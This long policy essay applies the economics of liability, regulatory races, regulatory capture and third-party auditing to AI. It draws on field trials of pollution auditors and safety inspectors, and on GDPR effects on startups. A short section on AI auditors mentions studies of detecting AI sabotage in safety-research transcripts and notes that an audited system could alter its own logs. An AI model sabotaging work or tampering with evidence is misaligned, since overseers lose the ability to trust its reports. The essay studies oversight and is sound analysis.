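So the tests support leaving the receptionist startup mostly to the courts. For the large laboratory, they support regulation of catastrophic risks and liability for ordinary accidents. The most worrying company is a new laboratory that trains a frontier model but has little money of its own. It could do as much damage as its biggest rival but could pay for much less of it. Yet the revenue threshold in the state laws would exempt it from the heavier duties.

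Shavell thought that governments had mostly chosen sensibly, since they leave typical accidents to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) adds that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator can't tell which companies are unusually dangerous, so it sets a minimum standard for all of them, and the threat of lawsuits gives the dangerous ones a reason to do more. This only works if a company that meets the standard can still be held liable. On this model, David Sacks is right to worry about approval replacing product liability, but the remedy is to keep liability alongside regulation.

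### A precaution that nobody buys

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $20 million precaution would reduce the chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. The expected harm (probability times amount) would fall from $100 million to $50 million. Because the precaution costs society $20 million and reduces expected harm by $50 million, somebody should buy it.

A company with $1 billion in assets would not spend $20 million on the precaution, even under strict liability. It can lose only $1 billion in a $10 billion disaster, so the precaution reduces its own expected loss by just $5 million, from $10 million to $5 million. The company would need $4 billion in assets to break even, because cutting the chance of losing $4 billion by 0.5 percentage points is worth $20 million. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it arises here even though the company is large by most standards and the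 law makes it fully responsible for the harm.

Ordinary negligence gives companies a somewhat stronger incentive to take the precaution than strict liability does. A careful company owes nothing under negligence, so the precaution removes its whole expected loss rather than half of it. A company with $2 billion in assets would break even, because 1% of $2 billion is $20 million, the price of the precaution. Shavell derives the general version of this result. The $1 billion company declines the precaution under either rule. But negligence requires the court to know that the precaution existed and was worth its price, which strict liability does not.

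Shavell lists six remedies:

- making a second party, such as a parent company, liable as well
- keeping companies with few assets out of the activity
- regulating liability insurance, usually by making it compulsory
- taxing the expected harm
- regulating safety directly
- using criminal penalties

The minimum-asset rule is the least targeted option. If the government barred every company with less than $4 billion, the remaining companies would take the precaution, but the rule would also exclude small companies whose products do far more good than harm. The tax is better targeted, because a company would pay $100 million without the precaution and $50 million with it. A $1 billion company could afford either amount, though it could never pay $10 billion. But to set the tax, the government would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

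### The investor's arithmetic

The same logic applies to a fund that has backed a startup. Suppose the startup has a 10% chance of paying the fund $1 billion, and a delay for outside testing would reduce this chance to 8%. The delay would cut the fund's expected payoff from $100 million to $80 million. If the fund cares only about money, it will vote against the delay unless the law makes waiting worth at least $20 million to it. This example does not show whether real funds behave this way.

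The table shows what the precaution would be worth to the company and to the fund under different rules. It uses the same accident as before and assumes for simplicity that the fund owns the whole startup. The precaution costs each of them $20 million.

| Legal arrangement | Worth to the $1 billion company | Worth to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strict liability, no insurance | $5 million | At most $5 million |
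| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer can see the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |
| Compulsory full insurance, and the insurer cannot see it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Enforced safety rule | Avoids the penalty | Avoids the penalty, and rivals have to wait too |

Insurance can therefore either solve the problem or make it worse. An insurer that would have to pay the full $10 billion charges at least $100 million without testing and perhaps $50 million with it. The fund then prefers to test, because testing leaves it $30 million ($80 million less a $50 million premium) and not testing leaves it nothing ($100 million less a $100 million premium). If the insurer can't tell who has tested, it charges everyone the same. The company then has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer will pay for a disaster. Shavell notes that forbidding liability insurance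 may be better than requiring it in such cases.

Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what. Few startups could raise $50 million for a premium, either. In this example, a startup that tests is still worth funding, but many with smaller prospects would never open. Losing those startups is good if their expected harm exceeds their value, but bad if the insurer has overestimated the harm.

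A safety rule avoids the need for a premium but requires enforcement. A company that breaks the rule saves $20 million and adds $5 million to its expected damages, so it gains $15 million. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fine has to exceed $150 million to deter it. The European maximum of €15 million for smaller providers would be far too low, although the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, which might cost the company much more. The regulator may also be wrong about the precaution. If the precaution costs $80 million instead of $20 million, the rule leaves society $30 million worse off.

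The rule's effect on the fund depends on why a delay hurts the startup's chances. A rule that makes everyone wait restores most of the two percentage points if they are lost to rivals who would overtake the startup while it waits, but it doesn't help if they are lost because the startup would run out of cash.

The law could also make investors pay for harm. Shavell describes lenders and parent companies as possible gatekeepers, who can stop a dangerous activity by withholding money and will have a reason to do so if they are liable. This would barely affect an ordinary venture fund. A fund with $200 million would raise the amount at stake from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, so the precaution would save $6 million instead of $5 million. A technology company with hundreds of billions of dollars would face the whole $10 billion loss and would want the precaution. Investor liability would therefore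 affect the large corporate backers of frontier laboratories most. It would also lead to more lawsuits, and investors would charge the startup for the risk they take on, which would leave the startup with less money for victims.

### Races between developers

A separate set of models covers the fund's fear of being overtaken. The best known is *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote at Oxford in 2013. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus its safety. The team with the most progress wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

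Each team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1 a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the amount of safety the leader can choose without being overtaken depends on its lead, *d*, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a little less than *s* − *d*. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower does better by overtaking when *s* is more than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the winner's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5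 and the lead stays the same, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is complete, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Knowing about each other's capability also makes disaster more likely. If two such teams knew neither their own capability nor their rival's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50% rather than 67%. This suggests that transparency laws could increase the risk if they reveal teams' capabilities to each other. A law that made teams publish their precautions might instead reduce it, since a team that can see its rival being careful has less reason to cut corners.

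In this model, a rule that imposed full safety on every team would remove the danger without changing who wins, because all of them would slow down equally. Now suppose a rule binds only one country, so that the leader, 0.3 ahead, must choose full safety while its foreign rival can choose any level. The rival beats the regulated team by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to about 30%. President Trump's argument about China therefore has some support in the model if the aim is to win, but even the one-sided rule is an improvement if the aim is to avoid a disaster.

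Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked in *To regulate or not* when regulating such a race would do more harm than good. In their model, teams copy whichever strategy has been doing better, as in models of biological evolution. An unsafe team moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses what it has gained.

In a short race, where the final prize is much larger than any income along the way, there are three possibilities. If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, the teams as a group do better by rushing, because the extra speed makes up for the occasional disaster. If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), teams come to choose caution without intervention, because reckless teams fail too often for others to copy them. Between the two values, all the teams would be better off if everyone were careful, but each team gains by rushing.

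For teams that can double their speed by skipping safety work, the boundaries are 50% and about 83%. A rule that requires caution helps between them, is unnecessary above 83%, and does harm below 50% by delaying useful technology. In a long race, the income earned along the way matters more, so the outcome depends on whether customers or regulators are likely to find out that a team has been unsafe.

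In the basic model, a 50% chance of disaster is tolerable because the disaster harms only the reckless team. If each disaster also did outsiders harm equal to nine times the value of the prize, rushing would be worthwhile only when the chance of disaster was below 5%. The result that regulation can be harmful is correct, but it applies to risks that developers mostly bear themselves, such as a failed product launch, and not to risks like an AI system breaking into hospitals.

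### Sharing a reputation

a16z's claim that a public backlash gives investors a reason to be careful also has a problem that economists have studied. When customers can't tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one company hurts the sales of all of them. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called this the reputation commons problem in 2002, by analogy with a pasture that every farmer may use and none has reason to protect.

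If an industry had ten AI companies of equal size, a scandal might cost it $10 billion in sales, or $1 billion per company. Suppose one company can spend $200 million to make the scandal five percentage points less likely. That would cut the industry's expected losses by $500 million but the company's own by only $50 million, so it doesn't spend the money, although it would benefit if another company did.

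The companies could agree on common standards, as chemical makers did in their Responsible Care program. But without penalties, a careless company can advertise its membership without changing its practices, and careless companies may gain the most from joining.

The problem is smaller in a concentrated industry. A company with half the market would save $250 million and buy the precaution by itself. The problem is also smaller if buyers can tell the companies apart, so published test results may do more good than a joint promise. No version of the argument applies to harm that customers never hear about.

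### Capture

The analysis so far has assumed that a regulator tries to reduce the total cost to society. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, disputed this in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because the state can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices.

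Politicians hear from the laboratories and not from households because each laboratory has far more at stake. A licensing rule that raised the combined profits of five laboratories by $1 billion a year would be worth $200 million a year to each of them, enough to hire many lobbyists. If the cost fell evenly on 130 million American households, each would lose less than $8 a year, so hardly anyone would read the bill.

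Stigler's theory gives Lonsdale's warning about an oligopoly a sound basis. But rules written for the industry wouldn't necessarily make AI more dangerous. A licensing system designed to exclude competitors might still require good tests, and the public would then get some safety at an inflated price. Companies can also capture a regulator to weaken its rules. The theory is a good reason to ask who would gain from each clause of a bill, but it's hard to use as an argument for self-governance, because a company that can influence an agency's rules can write its own even more easily.

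The present state laws don't look like a simple case of incumbents keeping competitors out, since an incumbent with that aim would hardly ask for an exemption for small competitors. Large companies may still prefer these laws to a stricter alternative.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and set out the full version in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They think governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI, and that companies lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should accept. So they would have government decide what result it wants and licensed private regulators work out how to achieve it.

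Their main example is testing frontier models for help with biological weapons, and it would work like this:

1. The government chooses an outcome. At first it might be a general principle, such as high confidence that a model won't make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins. Numerical targets could come later.
2. An expert group decides which testing companies are good enough to meet the principle, and the government licenses several of them.
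3. By a fixed date, every developer of a frontier model must sign a contract with one of these companies and pay its fees.
4. The private regulator invents its own tests and requirements. It can have more power than an auditor, including power to impose fines if the government authorizes them.
5. Developers can switch from one private regulator to another. They compare price and efficiency, and the license is supposed to guarantee the quality.
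6. The government keeps checking the results. It can put conditions on a license, suspend it or take it away.

The competition in step 5 makes the system a market. Hadfield and Clark expect it to attract private investment in better testing methods, just as competition among developers attracts investment in better models. In terms of Shavell's tests, the aim is regulation that doesn't require officials to know as much as the companies do.

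One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, since they pick it, pay it and can leave it. A regulator that finds few problems saves its customers months of work, so a strict one may have no customers.

Hadfield and Clark accept that this could happen, but reply that a private regulator with lax standards would risk its license. They also think supervision would be easier than it is now, because a government might watch five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Each regulator would have a motive to expose rivals that cheat, and the government would have more than one source of information. They concede that none of this works if the government doesn't want to enforce the rules or won't pay for oversight. As warnings, they cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes.

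The reply is convincing for industries with many companies and frequent accidents. If one private regulator's self-driving cars crash twice as often as another's, the government will know within a year. The reply is less convincing for rare catastrophes. Suppose the clients of a lax regulator have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and those of a strict one have a 0.5% chance. After ten years, the lax regulator has a 90% chance of a perfect record and the strict one has a 95% chance. The government can't tell them apart by results, so it would have to attack the models itself to see what the private testers had missed. Hadfield and Clark suggest such tests for drones, but testing frontier AI this way requires much of the government expertise that the market was meant to replace.

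Frontier AI also has too few developers for a market of private regulators. Perhaps ten companies train the most capable models, so supervising five or ten regulators instead would save little effort. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. Their system may be better suited to the many businesses that use AI in hiring, banking or medicine.

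Some of the risk that testers will be lenient comes from how they are paid, which the designers of a system can change. The government could assign testers at random or collect the fees in a common fund. Researchers have experimented with such arrangements for auditors in other industries. But developers would then be less able to switch testers, and switching drives the competition among them.

### What the states have enacted

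No state appears to have enacted the complete model, but two have enacted parts of it. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates the licenses but explicitly does not require any developer to buy the service. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" like those in the FRONTIER Act. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for instance over a conflict of interest.

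The law lets a verifier accept market-rate payment from the company it judges, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of bribery. It doesn't stop a company from rehiring verifiers that were lenient last year, which is the more likely problem.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them as a California-only system that could add to a patchwork of rules. OpenAI's support fits Stigler's theory, but a company that sincerely wanted better audits would also support the measures.

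Illinois has done nearly the opposite by requiring audits. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026), a year before California's register is due. The act has the same revenue threshold as the California and New York laws, so small startups will not have to pay for audits.

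The Illinois auditor has a narrower job than a private regulator. It checks whether the developer has followed its own safety framework, according to FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. In a regulatory market the government chooses the goal, but in Illinois the developer chooses it, within the subjects the law tells it to cover. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

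Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a way to license verifiers, and lawmakers may have a bill to consider in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the Illinois and California bills, describes licensing plans in California and Virginia but not in Illinois. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in Congress came closer to the full model than any of these laws, because it provided for licensed verifiers and required the biggest developers to retain one.

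California also considered rewarding developers with legal protection if they had their models verified. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that a later draft removed this presumption. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but does not settle the case. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, which Andrew Freedman runs, as the source of the bill.

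Hadfield and Freedman report that a bill in Ohio would create the same presumption. Companies need a reason to volunteer for an audit, and the presumption gives them one. But on Shavell's reasoning, it gives up part of the advantage of using rules and lawsuits together, because a developer that knew of a danger its verifier had missed would have less to fear from keeping quiet. California's compromise gives developers a weaker reason to volunteer but leaves victims a better chance of being compensated.

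### The assumptions behind the results

Each of these theories is valid under its own assumptions, and people who draw opposite conclusions from the theories often disagree about whether those assumptions are true.

| Result | What it assumes | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits make companies careful | Victims can prove their case, and the company can pay | Harm much larger than the company's assets |
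| Compulsory insurance restores caution | Insurers can see precautions and estimate the risk | The same premium for careful and careless companies |
| Racing developers cut safety | Safety work costs time, and coming second is worth much less | Customers who prefer careful companies, or safety work that improves the product |
| A safety rule can do more harm than good in a race | The reckless team bears most of the loss | Large losses to outsiders |
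| Companies neglect a shared reputation | Buyers can't tell one company from another | Test results that buyers trust |
| Regulators serve large companies | A few organized winners and many inattentive losers | An accident that makes voters pay attention |
| Private regulators compete on price, not leniency | The government can measure results | Disasters too rare to show up in anyone's record |

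The models also assume that probabilities are known, but for AI they are not. The $20 million precaution is worth buying if it reduces the chance of a $10 billion disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A regulator who believes the reduction is 0.5 points should require it, and one who believes it is 0.1 points should not, although both accept the same theory and have the same goal.

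## Field experiments on inspectors and auditors

Economists have tested whether auditors of polluting factories in India are lenient with the companies that choose and pay them. Related trials studied government inspectors in India and the United States. None of these experiments involved AI, but they are relevant because Illinois will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors from 2028, and the six companies in the White House accord are to hire theirs by 31 December.

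In a randomized trial, a lottery decides which companies come under a new rule or get inspected. Simple comparisons of inspected and uninspected factories are misleading because inspectors tend to go where there has just been an accident, so the factories they visit may have more injuries even if the visits do a lot of good.

### Auditors hired by the polluters

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant in the category the trial studied hired and paid a private audit firm, which had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The written rules included sensible safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the certificate of any auditor who filed false reports.

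The audit system still worked badly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the soot and dust in the same chimneys. The engineers found 59% of readings above the legal limit, while the auditors had reported only 7%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

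With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial on 473 plants. A lottery left 240 of them under the old system and put 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

1. A lottery chose the auditor, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
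4. In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants assigned to them by lottery than at plants that hired them. This is close to an ideal test of the claim that auditors chosen by a company are not independent, and the claim held in Gujarat. The new system didn't end the cheating. Auditors still reported 39% of their soot and dust readings as just below the limit, compared with only 14% in the back-checks.

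Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For organic waste in water, a difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter, at plants that averaged 191 against a limit of 30. The estimated difference depends partly on a few very dirty plants, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

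Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The likely reason is that truthful reports gave plants a reason to clean up only if punishment would follow, and the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a reading was just above it.

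The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonuses began, which is weaker evidence that they helped. The changes also depend on each other. A flat fee achieves little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and choosing auditors by lottery doesn't help much if the fee won't cover the cost of measuring.

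Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

The result counts against laws such as California's SB 813, which restricts a verifier's fee but lets the company choose the verifier. Auditors in Gujarat gained from a reputation for leniency because it attracted customers, and the new system removed that incentive by no longer letting plants choose their auditors.

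### Workplace inspections in California

Government inspectors don't have customers, so the main doubts about them are whether they prevent harm and how much they cost the companies they visit. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some companies in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these companies with 409 that had not been picked, matching each pair by industry and region, and then by number of employees.

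Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected companies relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 18%. The cost of injuries fell by 26%, with an interval of 8% to 51%. The researchers used workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' injury logs, because inspectors often make a company keep fuller logs, which makes its record look worse even as it becomes safer. Anyone who judges the new AI laws by the number of incidents developers report will run into the same problem.

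Inspections didn't seem to hurt the companies. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) put the effect on employment between a 0.5% fall and a 5.8% rise, which is good evidence against large job losses. The range for sales was wider, from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise, so the study could easily have missed a loss that the owners would have noticed.

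These companies had 34 employees on average, so the finding offers some reassurance to people who worry that inspections burden small firms. But it covers only the effect of being inspected, not the cost of complying with the rules, because the uninspected companies had to follow the same rules and presumably many of them did.

The study also bears on David Sacks's argument that companies which have to pay for harm will be careful without an official telling them to be. Employers in California already paid for injuries through workers' compensation insurance, yet inspections still reduced injury costs by about $6,600 a year per company, on Levine's figures, with no visible damage to the business. This suggests that the insurance had left hazards worth fixing. But small companies' premiums may not have reflected their own safety records very closely, in which case the problem was badly priced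 insurance rather than liability in general.

Levine described the study to Congress as a randomized trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. The U.S. Department of Labor's review classed it as nonexperimental and rated the evidence as moderate. The department's assessment is more accurate. The researchers didn't have a list of the companies that had been in the lottery and lost, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring, but they might have differed in ways nobody measured.

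A larger study of a federal program did have the list. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Those picked by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, or 4% fewer counting only the workplaces that inspectors visited. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce an effect that large about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong. The study found no significant effect on business outcomes.

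The 4% figure is probably too low, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied the same program and estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. Inspections very likely reduce injuries, but by less than the 26% fall in costs might suggest.

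### Which companies to inspect

Researchers tested the effect of more inspections, spread more fairly, in a trial of 960 polluting plants in Gujarat. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, a lottery put 481 plants in a group that would get at least one extra inspection a year and probably two or three. The regulator couldn't choose which plants in the group got the added visits. The group received more than twice as many inspections as the other 479 plants.

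Doubling the inspections raised compliance only slightly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, think this was because the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year but might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. These inspections found more extreme violators than the random ones did. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. That estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the trial, not from a direct comparison, so it's less certain than the finding on compliance.

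The regulator chose well despite poor information about which plants were polluting, but the researchers calculate that better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. In the United States, Johnson and colleagues found that better targeting of inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries.

Random assignment worked for auditors in one Gujarat trial and failed for inspections in the other because the trials randomized different things. When a lottery chooses the auditor, the company can't shop for a lenient one. The inspection trial used a lottery to choose the companies, which doesn't help when an official already has a fair idea of which ones have problems.

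For AI, this favors a law that lets an agency spend most of its time on the few models that worry it most, over one that requires the same yearly audit of every developer above a threshold. The risk is that the agency could also use that discretion to go easy on its friends. Gujarat's regulator mostly didn't, but one agency's record is weak evidence of what an AI regulator would do under pressure from very rich companies.

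### AI evaluators depend on developers for access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizations that assess frontier models get their funding from a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. So some evaluators depend less on developers' money than Gujarat's auditors did. But they still need developers to give them access to models and to confidential information about them. Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, under contracts they negotiate case by case and rarely publish. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may therefore lose access to the developer's next model.

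A central fund would therefore solve only part of the problem in AI. The law would also have to give the assigned evaluator a right of access and penalize developers that withheld it. Evaluators who depend on a developer for access can still criticize it, as METR's review of Anthropic shows, but a system shouldn't rely on their willingness to risk that access.

Brundage and colleagues discuss having auditors paid by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, and a levy on the whole industry, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence about how well they work. That seems too cautious as a comparison of the current arrangement with the alternatives. We can't tell from the Gujarat trial how lenient an AI auditor would be toward a developer that hired it, but the trial puts the burden of proof on people who think the auditor would be impartial.

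Disclosure is an easier reform. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports describe the auditors' pay, contractual restrictions and any incentives that could bias them. Disclosure would help readers who don't know who paid for a report. It would have done little in Gujarat, where regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers before the experiment that the audits were unreliable.

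A lottery would also be harder to run for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all doing much the same work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety assessment of frontier models. Their organizations also specialize, with Apollo Research concentrating on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so a lottery that ignored expertise would produce some useless audits. Evaluators also need time to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for auditors who need such time, such as accountants learning a client's books.

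### Measuring an AI auditor's honesty

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because an engineer could measure the same chimney with the same method and get a comparable reading. If an auditor's readings were repeatedly much lower, the auditor was probably cheating. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are less settled. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems audited other AI systems, and finds that the results can depend on the background material the auditor receives. In audits for harmful compliance, one auditor, GPT-5.6, refused so often that it produced usable results with only one kind of material. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree, and a bonus for matching the back-check might reward an evaluator for guessing what the back-checker would do.

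The evidence may also come from the company. A plant manager in Gujarat could turn the boiler down before a scheduled visit, but couldn't edit the sample once the auditor had taken it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that AI auditors usually work from logs and records that the audited system, its provider or its host could alter. If the auditor is an AI agent, it may run on the audited company's computers. The paper proposes grading independence instead of declaring an auditor independent or not. An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer might still get a low grade if it had to trust the developer's logs.

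Evaluators can also fail without any conflict of interest. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), 25 participants carried out 104 audits. The researchers didn't pay them for successful detection or compare different ways of paying them. No published trial yet seems to have randomized who selects or pays an AI evaluator.

Such a trial could measure how evaluators report, but not whether they prevent catastrophes, which are too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual significance level, researchers would need to observe about 4,700 company-years with strict evaluators and as many without. With ten developers, five in each group, that would take more than 900 years. Injuries and pollution are common enough that a trial with a few hundred companies could detect a difference within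 a decade.

A regulator without a reliable measuring instrument could still test evaluators by planting problems for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a scheme from economic theory in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could hide a known weakness in a copy of a model, give the copy to several evaluators and license only those that usually find the weakness. This would expose lazy or incompetent evaluators. It would be less effective at exposing lenient ones, who might behave well whenever they suspected a test, and it could cover only kinds of weakness that somebody already knows how to plant.

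## Natural experiments on what rules cost startups

Europe's privacy law seems to have reduced funding for young technology companies, at least for a year or two. This is some of the best evidence that regulation drives out small firms. But the privacy law applied to almost every company that handled personal data, whereas the American AI safety laws exempt nearly all startups.

Legislatures don't choose at random which companies must obey a law, so economists look for natural experiments, in which a law happens to affect one group and not a similar one. They then compare the changes in the two groups. If venture deals fall by 5% in Europe after a law and rise by 10% in the United States, Europe has about 14% fewer deals than if its deals had also risen by 10%. The method assumes that deals in both places would have changed by the same percentage without the law.

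### Venture deals after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in the European Union on 25 May 2018. It restricts how companies collect and use personal data, gives people the right to see and erase their data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared 21,726 European and American funding deals from July 2017 to September 2018. After the law took effect, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones. The size of the average deal fell by about 33%, which the paper reports as 39.6% because it uses a difference in logarithms.

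The published version of the study used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found a larger fall in the number of deals, 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effect was strongest in the first six months.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. In the first version, a different statistical method reduced the estimated fall in deals from 17.6% to 9%, and leaving out May 2018 raised it to 23%. The estimates are probably too low because the comparison group included American startups with European customers, which also had to obey the GDPR.

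There is only weak evidence that the law hit the youngest companies hardest. Deals fell by 19% for companies up to three years old and by 30% for those older than nine, with no clear effect on companies in between. In the published version, deals fell by 30.3% for the youngest companies, close to the average for all companies.

Wagman had funding from an organization called Data Catalyst. In a PR Newswire release, DCI, apparently the same organization, promoted the 26.1% figure and said it had implications for American privacy legislation. The sponsor's interest in the answer is a reason to check the work, but the researchers were frank about its limits, including that they couldn't tell whether investors had stopped funding startups or had moved the money to America.

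If Europe and the United States each had 100 deals a month and a law led investors to move ten from Europe to the United States, Europe would have 90 and the United States 110. Europe would be 18% behind, but the total would still be 200. If investors instead cancelled 18 European deals and moved none, Europe would also be 18% behind, but the total would fall to 182. European startups would lose funding in both cases, and comparing Europe with the United States alone can't distinguish the two. But if deals had moved only to the United States, Europe would be only 10% behind the rest of the world, and INFORMS says that the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results to the American one. So some of the deals were probably lost, unless investors moved them to many countries at once.

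American investors pulled back more than European ones. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%, while those led by Europeans fell by 13.0%, a result that is only weakly significant. Deals involving Americans were down by as much as 26% in the first ten months but by about 15% at the end of 2019, which suggests investors partly adapted.

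Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) revised that paper to test whether European industries that depend heavily on data did worse than other European industries, after allowing for the same difference in America. This comparison is better because it removes the effect of anything that hurt all European startups at once. Funding rounds with American investors and no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy industries.

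### Apps that left Google's store

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47%. The apps that disappeared had only 3.3% of the market, so few people probably missed them. The fall in new apps did more harm because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so some of the apps they didn't release would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

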